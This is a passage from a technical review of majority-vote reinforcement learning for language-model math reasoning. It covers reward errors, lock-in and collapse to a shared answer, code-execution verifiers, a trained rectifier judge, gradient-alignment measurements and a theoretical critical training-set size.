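| MATH-500 | 12.87% | 73.0 ± 3.8 | 74.6 ± 3.2 |

The gain was largest on AIME, where the check changed the fewest votes. A change can be from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right, so the rate of changes doesn't measure how many labels improved. The gains on AMC and MATH-500 are small relative to the variation between runs. But across five models and three benchmarks, code checks gave a higher score in all 15 comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance. Some of the majority-voting scores come from Zuo and colleagues' paper, so small differences in testing could favour one method.

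On MATH-500, the check added 0.2 points at Levels 1 and 2, 2.3 at Levels 3 and 4, and 2.0 at Level 5. Liao and colleagues describe the benefit as growing with difficulty. This is true of the percentage improvement, but the gain in points was slightly smaller at Level 5 than at Levels 3 and 4.

Part of the benefit comes from having a second model read the solution. On AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier without code execution raised the score from 15.8% to 18.3%, and adding code execution raised it to 20.8%. That verifier judged only 73.2% of rollouts correctly, which may explain why giving verified rollouts extra votes worked better than excluding the others.

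#### When the program repeats the mistake

Code execution catches arithmetic errors, but the program can still solve the wrong problem. The DAPO problem mentioned earlier asks how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, and the answer is 8. A solver that overlooks the word "positive" also counts 0 and gets 9. If the verifier misreads the problem the same way, its program prints 9 and the wrong rollout passes. When many rollouts make this mistake, the check could strengthen their majority.

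The verifier's instructions are meant to prevent this. They tell it to distrust the solution and work from the problem statement, but they also let it use the solution as a hint. Very small verifiers often ignored the instructions and wrote a program that only printed the solution's answer. When a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier checked a solver of the same size, average accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for ordinary voting.

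A model that checks its own rollouts seems especially likely to repeat its misreadings. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 16.7% on AIME when it acted as its own verifier and 20.8% with the coding model as verifier, though the model's poor programming could also explain the gap. Qwen3-4B scored 39.8% with its own checks and 40.0% with the coding model's, so self-checking doesn't always lower the score much.

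Translating a problem into a program is easier when its rules are explicit. On knights-and-knaves puzzles with two characters, Liao and colleagues had the verifier write logical constraints for a solver instead of Python code. Training with majority voting lowered one small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with the solver checks raised it to 78.5%.

### A judge trained on wrong majorities

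Shen and colleagues first audited the rewards in ordinary majority-vote training, then trained a model to correct them. The audit followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through 90 updates on 370 MATH-500 questions, with 32 rollouts per question. Reward accuracy barely changed, from 94.67% over the first 15 updates to 94.21% over the last 15, even though the model's pass@1 rose from 21.9% to 69.6% during training.

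In the last 15 updates, 82% of the reward errors were false positives (wrong rollouts that were rewarded), and the rest were false negatives (correct rollouts that were not). Under majority voting, at least half of the reward errors must be false positives, but here there were more than four for each false negative.

Over the whole run, 98.1% of correct rollouts and 12.5% of wrong ones earned the reward. J, the difference between these shares, was about +0.86, which is consistent with the model's improvement. Training on gold labels raised its final pass@1 to only 70.9%, so the wrong rewards reduced pass@1 only slightly in this run.

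#### What the rectifier learned

The correcting model, which Shen and colleagues call a rectifier, reads a problem and one solution, writes a short justification and scores the solution from 0 to 9. For the MATH-500 run, they trained a Qwen3-4B rectifier on solutions to 130 other MATH-500 questions with gold labels. If s is the score and c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, its training reward is

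1 − 2(s/9 − c)²

with a small deduction when the justification contradicts the score. A score of 9 therefore earns 1 on a correct solution and −1 on a wrong one.

Most of the training solutions were correct majority answers or wrong minority answers, so a judge could do well on them by following the vote. Shen and colleagues therefore gave the other solutions more weight. They counted each correct minority solution about 32 times as much as a correct majority solution, and each wrong majority solution about 11 times as much.

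They then froze the rectifier and used it while training the solver on the target questions. The rectifier scores one solution that gives the majority answer and accepts that answer if the score is at least 5. Otherwise, it checks the runner-up answer in the same way. If it accepts neither, every rollout gets a reward of 0 and the problem contributes no reward-based update. Yan and colleagues also abstain on some problems, but they use only the votes to decide which ones.

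On the same 92,160 rollouts as the majority vote, the rectifier cut false positives from 4,012 to 1,081 but raised false negatives from 1,088 to 2,284. It changed 357 wrong labels to abstentions and only 48 to correct labels, and it withheld 99 correct majority answers. A filter requiring a ten-vote lead removed about as many false positives but kept only 93.9% of the correct rewards, while the rectifier kept 97.9%.

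#### What better rewards achieved

The table gives pass@1 in per cent on the questions used for training, always with a Qwen3-4B rectifier.

| Model and questions | Before | Majority voting | With rectifier | Gold training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 21.9 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 (mean of three runs) | 46.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 14.0 | 20.2 | 24.8 | 24.7 |
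| Qwen3-4B, Level 5 of MATH | 69.4 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC 2023 | 12.4 | 49.5 | 60.2 | 88.2 |

Gold training is a generous comparison here, since it gives the model the answers to the test questions.

The Llama result is the clearest sign of lock-in. After training with majority-vote rewards, the model's pass@1 was 49.5% and its pass@32 was 50.0%, so it answered about half of the questions correctly almost every time and never solved the others in 32 attempts. Nearly half of the positive rewards during that run had gone to wrong answers. With the rectifier, pass@32 was 75.0%, even though the rectifier was trained only on MATH questions.

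The rectifier also adds computation, and Shen and colleagues tested whether longer majority-vote training would work as well. They continued five majority-vote runs until each had used about as much computing time as the matching rectified run, not counting the rectifier's own training. Qwen3-1.7B then reached 59.1% on AMC and 23.8% on AIME, compared with 59.4% and 24.8% with the rectifier. Much of Qwen's original gain could therefore have come from extra training. But Llama fell to 47.5% on AMC, compared with 60.2% with the rectifier.

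Some of the benefit also comes from the judging model's existing ability. An untrained Qwen3-4B judge raised Qwen3-1.7B's AMC score to 59.2%, almost the same as the 59.4% with a trained rectifier. On AIME, an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave worse results than ordinary voting, but training it reversed this.

Two problems show why discarding a wrong vote may not correct an error. One asks for the smallest integer at which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is defined. The answer is 1, but most rollouts gave 3. The rectifier chose the minority answer at three updates, and 1 later became the majority answer. By the end, 24 of 32 samples were correct, compared with none after ordinary voting. Shen and colleagues picked this case for its large difference, so it isn't typical. On the other problem, the rectifier abstained on all eight visits, so the wrong answer never earned a reward, but the final model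 still gave no correct answers.

### How much outside evidence each method needs

| Method | Gold labels | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Every training problem | None |
| CARE | 20% of problems in each batch, or about 7,000 purchases over two passes | None |
| Code checks | None | A coding model and an interpreter, for every rollout in the vote |
| Rectifier | 30 to 130 separate questions where the budget is documented | A judging model, for at most two solutions per problem |

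CARE needs labels during training because it chooses problems based on the model's current rollouts. The rectifier needs labels only beforehand, but the labeled questions must be similar enough to the target questions for its judgments to apply to them. Code checks need no labels, but they work only where a program can test the answer.

Comparing gains across methods would be misleading because the models, datasets and tests differ. On MATH-500, code checks and the rectifier each improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by less than two points, but training on gold labels improved it only slightly more.

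The coding model and the rectifier also stay fixed while the solver trains, so the solver's growing confidence can't change how they judge answers, as it changes a vote. They should therefore help against collapse, but neither experiment tested this. Liao and colleagues trained on at most 500 questions and Shen and colleagues on at most 600. At that scale, a model can become more consistent in its wrong answers without collapsing to one answer for every question. Only Wang, Lu and colleagues tested an intervention on a dataset as large as DAPO-17k, where training with ordinary voting did collapse.

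## Whether wrong votes cancel out across a batch

When Wang, Lu and colleagues masked the wrong votes, training stayed stable, which suggests that wrong votes destabilize it. In October 2026, Wilson and Huang came close to the opposite conclusion after comparing the update from majority voting with the update that gold labels would have produced from the same rollouts. The two updates pointed in nearly the same direction, although many votes were wrong. They argue that errors on different problems push the weights in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, so even frequent errors do little harm unless they have something in common. Their measurements support this for about the first 20 steps of training, but the collapses in other studies came later.

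### One set of weights for every problem

All problems share the model's weights, and each training step adds up the gradients from the whole batch, so the model's output on one problem also depends on the labels of the others.

Wilson and Huang measured this effect. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the output on that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another problem's gradient. With eight problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for 3% to 30% of the change in the output on that problem, depending on the model. With 64 or more, it accounted for less than 1%.

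The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems that the model sometimes solved but whose majority answer was wrong. By a first-order estimate, the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Nearly all of this improvement came from the other problems in the batch, which contributed almost exactly as much as they would have with gold labels. A problem's own wrong vote also helped very slightly on average. A wrong vote can help because it still gives a reward of 0 to unreadable rollouts and rarer wrong answers, as the gold label would.

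The figure of less than 1% covers any change in the output, including changes of wording. A problem's own label could affect the choice between two particular final answers more than this figure suggests.

### Comparing the two updates

An update is a list of numbers, one for each weight, and the cosine between two updates measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Wilson and Huang stored a compressed gradient for every rollout, which let them compute the update for any reward without sampling new rollouts.

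A cosine of 1 is too strict a standard for two updates from different problems. Most of a problem's gradient is specific to that problem, so even two gold updates are far from parallel. A more realistic ceiling is the cosine between the gold updates from two random halves of the problems. The majority-vote update from one half was then compared with the gold update from the other.

The last step corrects for the noise that comes from using a limited number of problems:

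corrected cosine = X / √(Y × Z)

Here X is the cosine between the majority-vote update from one half of the batch and the gold update from the other half. Y is the cosine between the two halves' gold updates, and Z is the cosine between their majority-vote updates. Noise lowers all three, and the division largely removes its effect. The corrected cosine therefore estimates how well the majority-vote and gold updates would agree if the batch were unlimited. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, X is 0.360, Y is 0.371 and Z is 0.352, so the corrected cosine is about 1.00.

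| Model | Problems | Gold and gold | Majority vote and gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 636 | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 164 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 151 | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 247 | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 208 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

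Before training, the corrected cosine is within error of 1 for all five models. An estimate can exceed 1 even though a true cosine can't. The evidence is much stronger for some models than for others. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the lower limit of 0.988 allows an angle of up to about 9 degrees between the two directions, while for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the lower limit of 0.921 allows up to about 23 degrees.

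### When errors cancel

Wilson and Huang divide the difference between the two updates into two parts. Shrinkage, β, is the fraction of the gold update that majority voting fails to deliver. Misdirection, R, is the length of the part at right angles to the gold update, divided by the length of the gold update. Together they determine the cosine:

cosine = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

Shrinkage alone acts like a lower learning rate, provided β stays below 1. Misdirection sends the model somewhere else.

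How large the misdirection becomes depends on how the errors add up. A hundred arrows of length 1 that all point the same way add up to a length of 100. If they point in unrelated directions, they add up to about 10, the square root of their number. Gold gradients agree slightly from problem to problem, so in a large batch their sum grows almost in proportion to the number of problems, while the sum of unrelated errors grows only with the square root. The formula for misdirection is

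R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

where B is the number of problems in the batch and ε is the fraction with a wrong label. The typical lengths of one problem's error and of its gold gradient are s_e and s_g. The last two symbols, ρ_e and ρ_g, measure how well errors on different problems align with each other and how well gold gradients do. When all the vectors have the same length, this alignment is simply their average cosine.

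Suppose 30% of the labels in a batch of 256 are wrong, ρ_g is 0.022, errors are as long as gold gradients, and there is no shrinkage. If the errors are unrelated, ρ_e is 0, R² is 0.3 / 6.61, or about 0.045, and the cosine is 0.98. If ρ_e is 0.045, R² rises to 0.3 × 4.41 / 6.61, or about 0.20, and the cosine falls to 0.91. Larger batches help only when the errors are unrelated.

| Problems in the batch | Cosine, unrelated errors | Cosine, errors with alignment 0.045 |
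|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.92 |

With related errors, misdirection can't fall below ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g), which is 0.43 here. This floor is proportional to the error rate. With 70% of the labels wrong, the cosine would be only 0.71 even with an unlimited batch. The conclusion that the error rate hardly matters therefore applies only to unrelated errors.

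The measured errors were close to unrelated. In Qwen3-4B-Base, gold gradients had an alignment of 0.022 on problems with a correct majority and 0.0066 on problems with a wrong one. The vote's errors had alignments of 0.0004 and 0.0002, respectively, no higher than with a random reward. On the whole batch, R was 0.43 and the cosine was 0.93.

Misdirection can fall even as wrong majorities become more common. Wilson and Huang later used the same 256 problems to compare the untrained model with the model after 20 steps of majority-vote training. Among problems with both right and wrong rollouts, the share with a wrong majority rose from about a third (41 of 125) to about half (81 of 165), while misdirection fell from 0.48 to 0.24.

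The formula doesn't cover shrinkage, which could be severe on some kinds of problem. When the rollouts contain only two answers, one of them right, a wrong vote reverses the problem's whole gradient. Wang, Lu and colleagues obtain the same reversal as the extreme case of a bound on how well a single problem's majority-vote and gold gradients can agree. These errors lie along the gold direction, so they would add up instead of cancelling. If the reversed problems supplied 30% of the gold update, only 40% of it would remain, and above 50% the update would point backwards. Shrinkage was close to zero in the measured batch, but that batch consisted of mathematics problems with many possible answers, and yes-or-no questions could behave quite differently.

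### Flipping labels at random and by a shared rule

To vary the structure of the errors without changing their number, Wilson and Huang corrupted the gold rewards of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's rollouts in two ways. One flipped rewards at random. The other flipped the same fraction by applying one rule to every problem, which took the reward away from the longest correct rollouts and gave it to the shortest wrong ones.

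| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

At 20%, random flips left the direction intact, while the shared rule nearly destroyed it. At 30%, the shared rule turned the update away from the gold direction altogether. (The random-flip figure for 30% is too noisy for an interval.)

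If each reward flips at random with probability ε, the expected advantages are 1 − 2ε times the gold ones, so flipping 20% of rewards leaves 60% of the expected update, in the same direction. A random flip affects one rollout, whereas a wrong vote rewards every rollout that gives the wrong answer and none that gives the right one. The test therefore shows that errors with a common pattern can do severe damage, but evidence that real votes lack such a pattern has to come from the measured alignments.

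The experiment also tested other rewards. A random vote, which rewards the answer of one randomly chosen rollout, had a corrected cosine of 0.961 with the gold direction, and a separately trained reward model had 0.982. Majority voting had a higher cosine, 0.997, but the narrow range calls for caution. Since even a random vote comes this close to the gold direction, a reward can have a high cosine without being especially good at finding correct answers.

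The reward model's results also fit poorly with the idea that alignment between errors decides the outcome. Its errors were more strongly aligned (0.054) than those of the shared rule at 20% (0.043), yet its update stayed close to gold. This may be because much of its shared error lies along the gold direction, where it changes the update's length more than its direction.

### Problems the model never solves

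The main comparison leaves out problems on which every rollout gets the same gold reward, because gold labels produce no update there. In the first Qwen3-4B-Base batch, this excluded 92 of the 256 problems. They include problems where the rollouts give different answers that are all wrong, which is where majority voting seems most likely to reinforce a wrong answer.

Wilson and Huang repeated the comparison with all 256 problems. The corrected cosine was 0.985 (interval 0.940 to 1.073), so the expected direction hardly changed. But the majority-vote update grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the gold update, and misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. These figures imply that the cosine on the actual batch fell from about 0.93 to 0.89.

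The part of the majority-vote update that lies along the gold direction also grew, from about 1.06 to 1.44 times the gold update. So the problems with no correct rollouts moved the model substantially in the gold direction, even though every positive reward on them went to a wrong answer. Those rewards can't have taught the model the right answers to those problems, so the common direction must contain something more general that both kinds of reward encourage.

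Part of the agreement probably comes from learning to finish with a readable answer, which both kinds of reward encourage whatever the correct answer is. In the gold run, the share of rollouts with a readable answer rose from 67% at the first step to 84% by step 8. Better working habits could also contribute. Measuring the cosine for a reward that accepts any readable answer would show how much of the agreement concerns mathematics, but Wilson and Huang did not include such a reward.

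### Two runs on the same problems

Wilson and Huang also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on DeepScaleR, a set of about 29,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with gold labels. At each step, both runs used the same batch of 256 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and no penalty for diverging from the base model. Each run lasted 26 steps, covering less than a quarter of the problems and repeating none.

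By step 20, majority-vote training had corrected errors on problems that were not in its training set. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500 (level 5), and 13 of those 66 (19.7%) now had a correct majority, compared with 7.3% when the same trained model was sampled again. Only three of the 68 correct majorities became wrong.

Because these problems weren't in the training batches, the corrections must have come from updates on other problems. The sharpening theorem treats each problem alone, so it can't explain these corrections. The threefold difference is imprecise because it compares 13 problems with four. But maj@64 on the level-5 problems also rose, from 50.3% to 58.5%, and the interval for the gain was 3.0 to 13.8 points.

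Gold training still ended ahead. The table shows accuracy on all of MATH-500 at step 20.

| Measure | Majority voting | Gold training |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in maj@1 (points) | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| Gain in maj@64 (points) | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| Final maj@64 | 77.2% | 84.5% |

Training on majority votes achieved about nine tenths of gold training's gain in single-answer accuracy but only about a quarter of its gain in maj@64. So the model improved mostly because it more reliably gave the answers that had already won the vote, though it also corrected some wrong majority answers.

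The difference was already visible at step 10. In two runs of each kind with different random seeds, maj@64 on the level-5 problems was 53.7% and 54.5% with majority voting and 58.5% and 59.5% with gold labels. Wilson and Huang describe this gap as comparable to the variation between seeds, but it is about five times as large. Doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't help, which rules out the simple explanation that the batch had too few problems for the errors to cancel. Two updates can agree almost perfectly in expectation at each step and still produce models that differ on the problems that matter most, those whose majority answer is wrong.

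The agreement also weakened at step 10, when the full-batch cosine between the majority-vote and gold updates fell to 0.81. The gold updates from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.265, and the majority-vote updates from the two halves agreed too weakly to give a reliable corrected cosine. A second run showed the same dip. Wilson and Huang can't explain it, though it fits their formula, in which errors cancel less well when the gold gradients have less in common. By step 20, the corrected cosine was back at 1.000.

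### Why longer runs still collapse

These runs ended at about the point where others began to fail. The table compares them with three longer ones.

| Study | Problems per step | Steps | Rollout groups processed | Result of majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Huang | 256 | 26 | About 6,700 | Improved |
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | 16 | 400 to 600 at the peak | 6,400 to 9,600 at the peak | Collapsed after the peak |
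| Wang, Lu and colleagues, DAPO | 64 | About 540 | About 35,000 | Collapsed |
| *Don't Peek at the Answer*, MATH | 128 | About 350 | 45,000 | Collapsed on Qwen3-1.7B-Base |

The difference from the DAPO run is even greater when measured in updates. Wilson and Huang made two updates per step, for a total of 52, at the same learning rate that Shafayat and colleagues used for hundreds of steps. Both teams used a version of the Adam optimizer, which largely evens out the size of the updates, so the weights in Wilson and Huang's run had probably moved much less.

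The majority-vote run showed some early signs of trouble. The gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy widened from 9 to 15 points, while it hardly changed in the gold run. Entropy also rose sharply after step 15, as it did around the turning point on DAPO. Wilson and Huang leave that stage out of their analysis.

#### Errors that add up over time

Errors must cancel across steps as well as across problems for majority voting to keep tracking gold training. Wilson and Huang tested this between steps 3 and 11. The errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. The total error grew slightly faster than a random walk. It increased roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.594, compared with 0.540 when the sign of each step's error was randomized to act as a random walk.

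That alone wouldn't cause a collapse. If these cosines stayed fixed and every step had the same length, the errors from 500 steps would add up to about four times the length of a random walk, and the gold updates to about 14 times. The total error would then be smaller relative to the gold signal than it is in a single step. A collapse seems to require that the errors become more alike during training or that the gold signal fades.

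*Don't Peek at the Answer* explains how the first could happen. Its theoretical argument starts from the same fact as Wilson and Huang's, that all problems share the model's weights, but reaches the opposite conclusion. In its simplified model, each possible final answer has a parameter that affects every problem. When the answer 1 wins the vote on one problem, the update raises that answer's parameter and makes 1 a little more likely on every problem. The answer 1 then wins more votes, which raises the parameter again. The argument shows that this feedback can happen but doesn't predict when it will dominate.

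The average alignment between errors might not reveal the feedback at the start. Suppose one in 20 wrong votes is for the answer "1", the errors from those votes have an average cosine of 0.1 with each other, and all other errors are unrelated. The average cosine over all pairs is then 0.05² × 0.1, or 0.00025. The random reward gave 0.0003 to 0.0007 before training, so this common error would be too small to detect. But the alignment would grow with the square of the share of wrong votes for "1".

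The shared error may also be concentrated in very few tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* found that under majority voting the model's divergence from the base model rose sharply on the final-answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning. In a variant that rewards each answer by its vote share, training stayed stable when the answer tokens received none or a quarter of the usual update, gradually deteriorated at half, and quickly collapsed at three quarters. A cosine computed over whole solutions could miss such an error, because they contain hundreds of reasoning tokens and only a few answer tokens. Adam might also amplify the error, since it makes relatively larger changes to weights whose gradients are small but consistent. The measured cosines would not capture this effect because they use the gradients before Adam rescales them.

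#### Horizon, data and repetition

The difference in training length best reconciles these results. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had a corrected cosine of 0.998 before training, yet in the longer run it came to answer "1" to nearly every problem. That run collapsed even though it used 128 problems per step, well above the 43 at which Wilson and Huang estimate that the common signal overtakes the problem-specific part for this model.

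The training data probably affect how soon collapse happens. DAPO's integer answers may make errors on different problems more alike, although Wilson and Huang did not measure this. Integer answers aren't necessary for collapse, though, because training on MATH also led to it.

Repeated training on the same problems explains lock-in, as in He and colleagues' run on 32 problems, better than it explains collapse. On DAPO, collapse began during the first pass.

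The masking experiment is compatible with all of this, since masking would prevent collapse even if only the related errors late in training were harmful. A better test would be to measure the alignment between errors throughout a run that collapses. If Wilson and Huang are right about what matters, this alignment should rise before accuracy falls.

### Labels from a frozen model

Wilson and Huang conclude that the labels must come from the current model. They took the rollouts from step 20 of the majority-vote run and relabelled them with the untrained model's majority answers. These frozen labels were right on 33% of the problems, almost as many as the current votes (35%). But they produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current votes, and their misdirection was slightly higher (0.29 against 0.24).

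Shafayat and colleagues had found the reverse on DAPO, where labels from the frozen base model kept training stable and performed about as well as current votes. They trained on the frozen labels long enough to see whether accuracy collapsed, whereas Wilson and Huang compared labels at a single step and never trained a model on the frozen ones.

The frozen labels were also at a disadvantage in the single-step test. The model had spent 20 steps learning from its own current votes, so its rollouts had moved towards the answers those votes favoured and away from some of the stored ones. A problem contributes nothing when no rollout gives its stored answer. A model trained on the frozen labels from the start would have moved towards the stored answers instead.

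A loss of 37% also might not matter much in a long run. Wilson and Huang themselves say that shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, and that Adam compensates for most of it if it stays roughly constant. Even without that compensation, training would need only about 1.6 times as many steps to move as far in the gold direction.

Current votes seem better for a short run, because they follow the gold update more closely at each step. In a long run, labels whose errors can't change with the model could be worth the slower progress.

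## How many problems can be pulled toward one shared answer

Errors that change along with the model seem to cause collapse only when the training set is large enough. He et al. found that training on random DAPO problems stayed stable with 128 problems and collapsed with 512. Ding explains this kind of limit as a race between two effects. Majority-vote training makes the model surer of its separate answer to each problem, but it also strengthens any bias that moves all the answers the same way. Adding problems slows the first effect but not the second, so with enough problems the bias overtakes the separate answers and the model gives one answer to everything.

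### One problem with two possible answers

Ding leaves out the reasoning and reduces each problem to a choice between two final answers, + and −. The model answers + with probability p. The logit z is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). It is 0 when the two answers are equally likely, positive when + is more likely, and negative when − is more likely. For example, z is 0.5 when p is 62% and 1.0 when p is 73%.

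Suppose each vote uses three rollouts and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward. If all three rollouts agree, z doesn't change. If they split two to one, the update moves z by a fixed amount towards the majority answer. The answer + wins such a split with probability 3p²(1 − p), and − wins with probability 3p(1 − p)². The average push on z is proportional to the difference, and therefore to

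F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Ding mostly uses the raw reward without subtracting the mean, so the average push is exactly F. GRPO multiplies this push by √2, which changes the speed of training but not the shape of F.

F is positive when + leads and negative when − leads, so each problem moves towards whichever answer already leads. The push is strongest at a logit of 1.32, where the leading answer has 79% of the samples and F is 0.096. Beyond that, the push weakens because the rollouts agree so often that they provide little signal.

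### A parameter that every problem shares

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) had already shown in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* that, in training with correct labels, reinforcing one solution to a problem can suppress other correct solutions to a related problem through the model's shared weights. But they analysed a single update and a pair of problems, so their analysis can't give a limit on the size of a training set.

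Ding gives N problems the logits

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to problem i alone, v is common to all the problems, and λ sets how strongly v affects each of them. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. The parameter for the answer 1 in the theoretical argument of *Don't Peek at the Answer* plays the same role.

On average, a training step of size η changes each logit by

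(η/N) × F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

The left-hand term is the problem's own sharpening, and it contains 1/N because each problem makes up that share of the training data. The right-hand term comes from v, which accumulates updates from every problem, so it doesn't shrink as N grows. It has two factors of λ because each problem changes v in proportion to λ, and v then changes every logit in proportion to λ.

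If the model favours + on half the problems and − on the other half, equally strongly, their pushes on v cancel. A small shift common to all the logits makes the pushes unequal. Suppose the logits are +0.5 and −0.5, and a shift of 0.1 moves them to +0.6 and −0.4. The pushes are now +0.067 and −0.047, which average +0.010, so v moves further in the direction of the shift. If the logits start at +2 and −2, the same shift gives pushes of +0.076 and −0.084, which average −0.004, so the shift shrinks.

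The difference depends on the slope of F. Below a logit of 1.32, F rises with confidence, so problems where a shift has raised the model's confidence push harder than those where the shift has lowered it. Above 1.32, the problems with raised confidence push less hard.

### The critical number of problems

A shared shift can therefore grow only until the problems' own sharpening carries them past 1.32. If they start at a logit of size a, sharpening raises a at the rate (η/N)F(a), while the logarithm of the shift grows at the rate ηλ²F′(a), where F′ is the slope of F. Dividing the growth rate by the sharpening rate removes both time and the step size, leaving λ²N × F′(a)/F(a). Adding this up from the starting logit to 1.32 gives the total growth:

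ln(final shift / initial shift) = λ²NG, where G = ln(0.096 / F(a))

The initial shift comes from chance, since the sampled answers in a batch never balance exactly. In Ding's simulations, collapse became more likely than not when λ²NG reached about 2.6, which means that the shift had grown about 13-fold. The critical number of problems is then

N ≈ 2.6 / (λ²G)

The table gives this number for λ = 0.1, along with the simulated value where Ding reports one.

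| Initial logit | Share of samples with the favoured answer | G | Critical N from the formula | Critical N in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 54% | 1.64 | About 160 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.51 | About 500 | 536 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.057 | About 4,500 | – |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.026 | About 10,000 | 8,740 |
| Above 1.32 | Above 79% | 0 | No limit | No collapse |

Raising the model's initial share from 62% to 73% makes the critical number about nine times as large. This fits He and colleagues' finding that base models with higher entropy collapsed sooner than their fine-tuned versions.

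Ding chose λ = 0.1 for illustration, and nobody has measured λ in a language model. Doubling λ would divide every number from the formula by four, so the figure of about 500 doesn't confirm the limit that He and colleagues observed.

According to the equations, each problem in a very large training set hardly sharpens by itself, while the shared shift grows at the same rate per step regardless of N. Collapse should therefore take roughly the same number of steps for any sufficiently large set, and it can happen during the first pass through the data. Both patterns had appeared in the earlier runs on DAPO.

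### Confident answers can be stable and wrong

The true answer doesn't appear in F, so a model that gives the same wrong answer in 90% of its samples is exactly as resistant to the pull toward a shared answer as one that is right in 90% of them. Training then makes the first model give its wrong answer even more often, causing lock-in without collapse.

In Ding's simulations of confident models, the initial majority answer was right on 80% of the problems, and the initial logits were 1.4, 1.6 or 2.0. Ding ran each of 18 combinations of logit, λ and N 16 times, with up to 16,384 problems and mostly ten times the usual training length. The answer did not change on any problem, so accuracy stayed at 80%.

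Real training sets mix confident and uncertain problems. When 30% of the problems started at a logit of 0.3 and the rest at 2.0, collapse still happened, but the critical number rose to about 14,700. When the logits were spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5, no run collapsed even with 24,000 problems, because the confident problems damped the shift from the start. Average confidence alone doesn't determine the outcome, because the slope of F has to be averaged over the individual problems.

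Ding suggests starting with problems on which the model is already confident, but did not test this. Shafayat and colleagues came close to testing it when they trained on the DAPO problems with the largest initial majorities, and their runs were stable. High initial confidence can explain why training stayed stable on several thousand problems, but local overfitting, which He and colleagues use to explain why small sets are safe, doesn't obviously do so.

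### Simulations of the race

The simulations sample real votes and train on random batches, so they test whether the formula still holds under the noise that its derivation leaves out. In runs that collapsed, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the share of problems with the same true answer. The chance of collapse rose from 0 to 1 as N increased by a factor of three or four. Near the critical number, runs with identical settings could collapse or not, depending on chance in the early votes.

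Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60, a slightly larger drop than the formula predicts. Batch size mattered much less. With a fixed step size, a batch 16 times as large roughly doubled the critical number, because larger batches average away some of the noise that starts the shift.

Allowing more than two possible answers and using the Adam optimizer bring the simulations closer to language-model training. With three, four or six answers, collapse came when the quantity corresponding to λ²NG was about 2.1 or 2.2, so extra answers don't offer much protection. With Adam, the critical number was 899 at λ = 0.2, about nine times its value with plain gradient steps, and it still varied with 1/λ². At λ = 0.1 and an initial logit of 0.5, the limit would therefore be about 3,500 problems with Adam instead of 500.

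Larger groups of rollouts also raised the critical number, from 548 with three rollouts under GRPO to 1,557 with 16. The critical number determines whether a run collapses, not how quickly, so this is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that runs with 16 or 32 rollouts collapsed earlier than those with four or eight. Larger groups also make F steeper for uncertain problems. At an even split, it is 1.5 times as steep with five rollouts as with three, so the shared shift grows faster at the same learning rate. On a set as large as DAPO-17k, that could cause earlier collapse despite the higher critical number.

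### A network with and without a shared direction

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained it briefly with correct labels, to between 82% and 92% accuracy, and then switched to majority votes for a total of 924 runs.

In the ordinary version of the network, most runs collapsed. With the less accurate of two starting points and the lowest sampling temperature, none of six runs collapsed with 16 training problems, and all six did with 512 or more. A higher temperature makes the initial answers less certain without changing the weights. From the more accurate starting point, 17 of 42 runs collapsed at temperature 1, 35 at temperature 2, and 38 at temperature 3.

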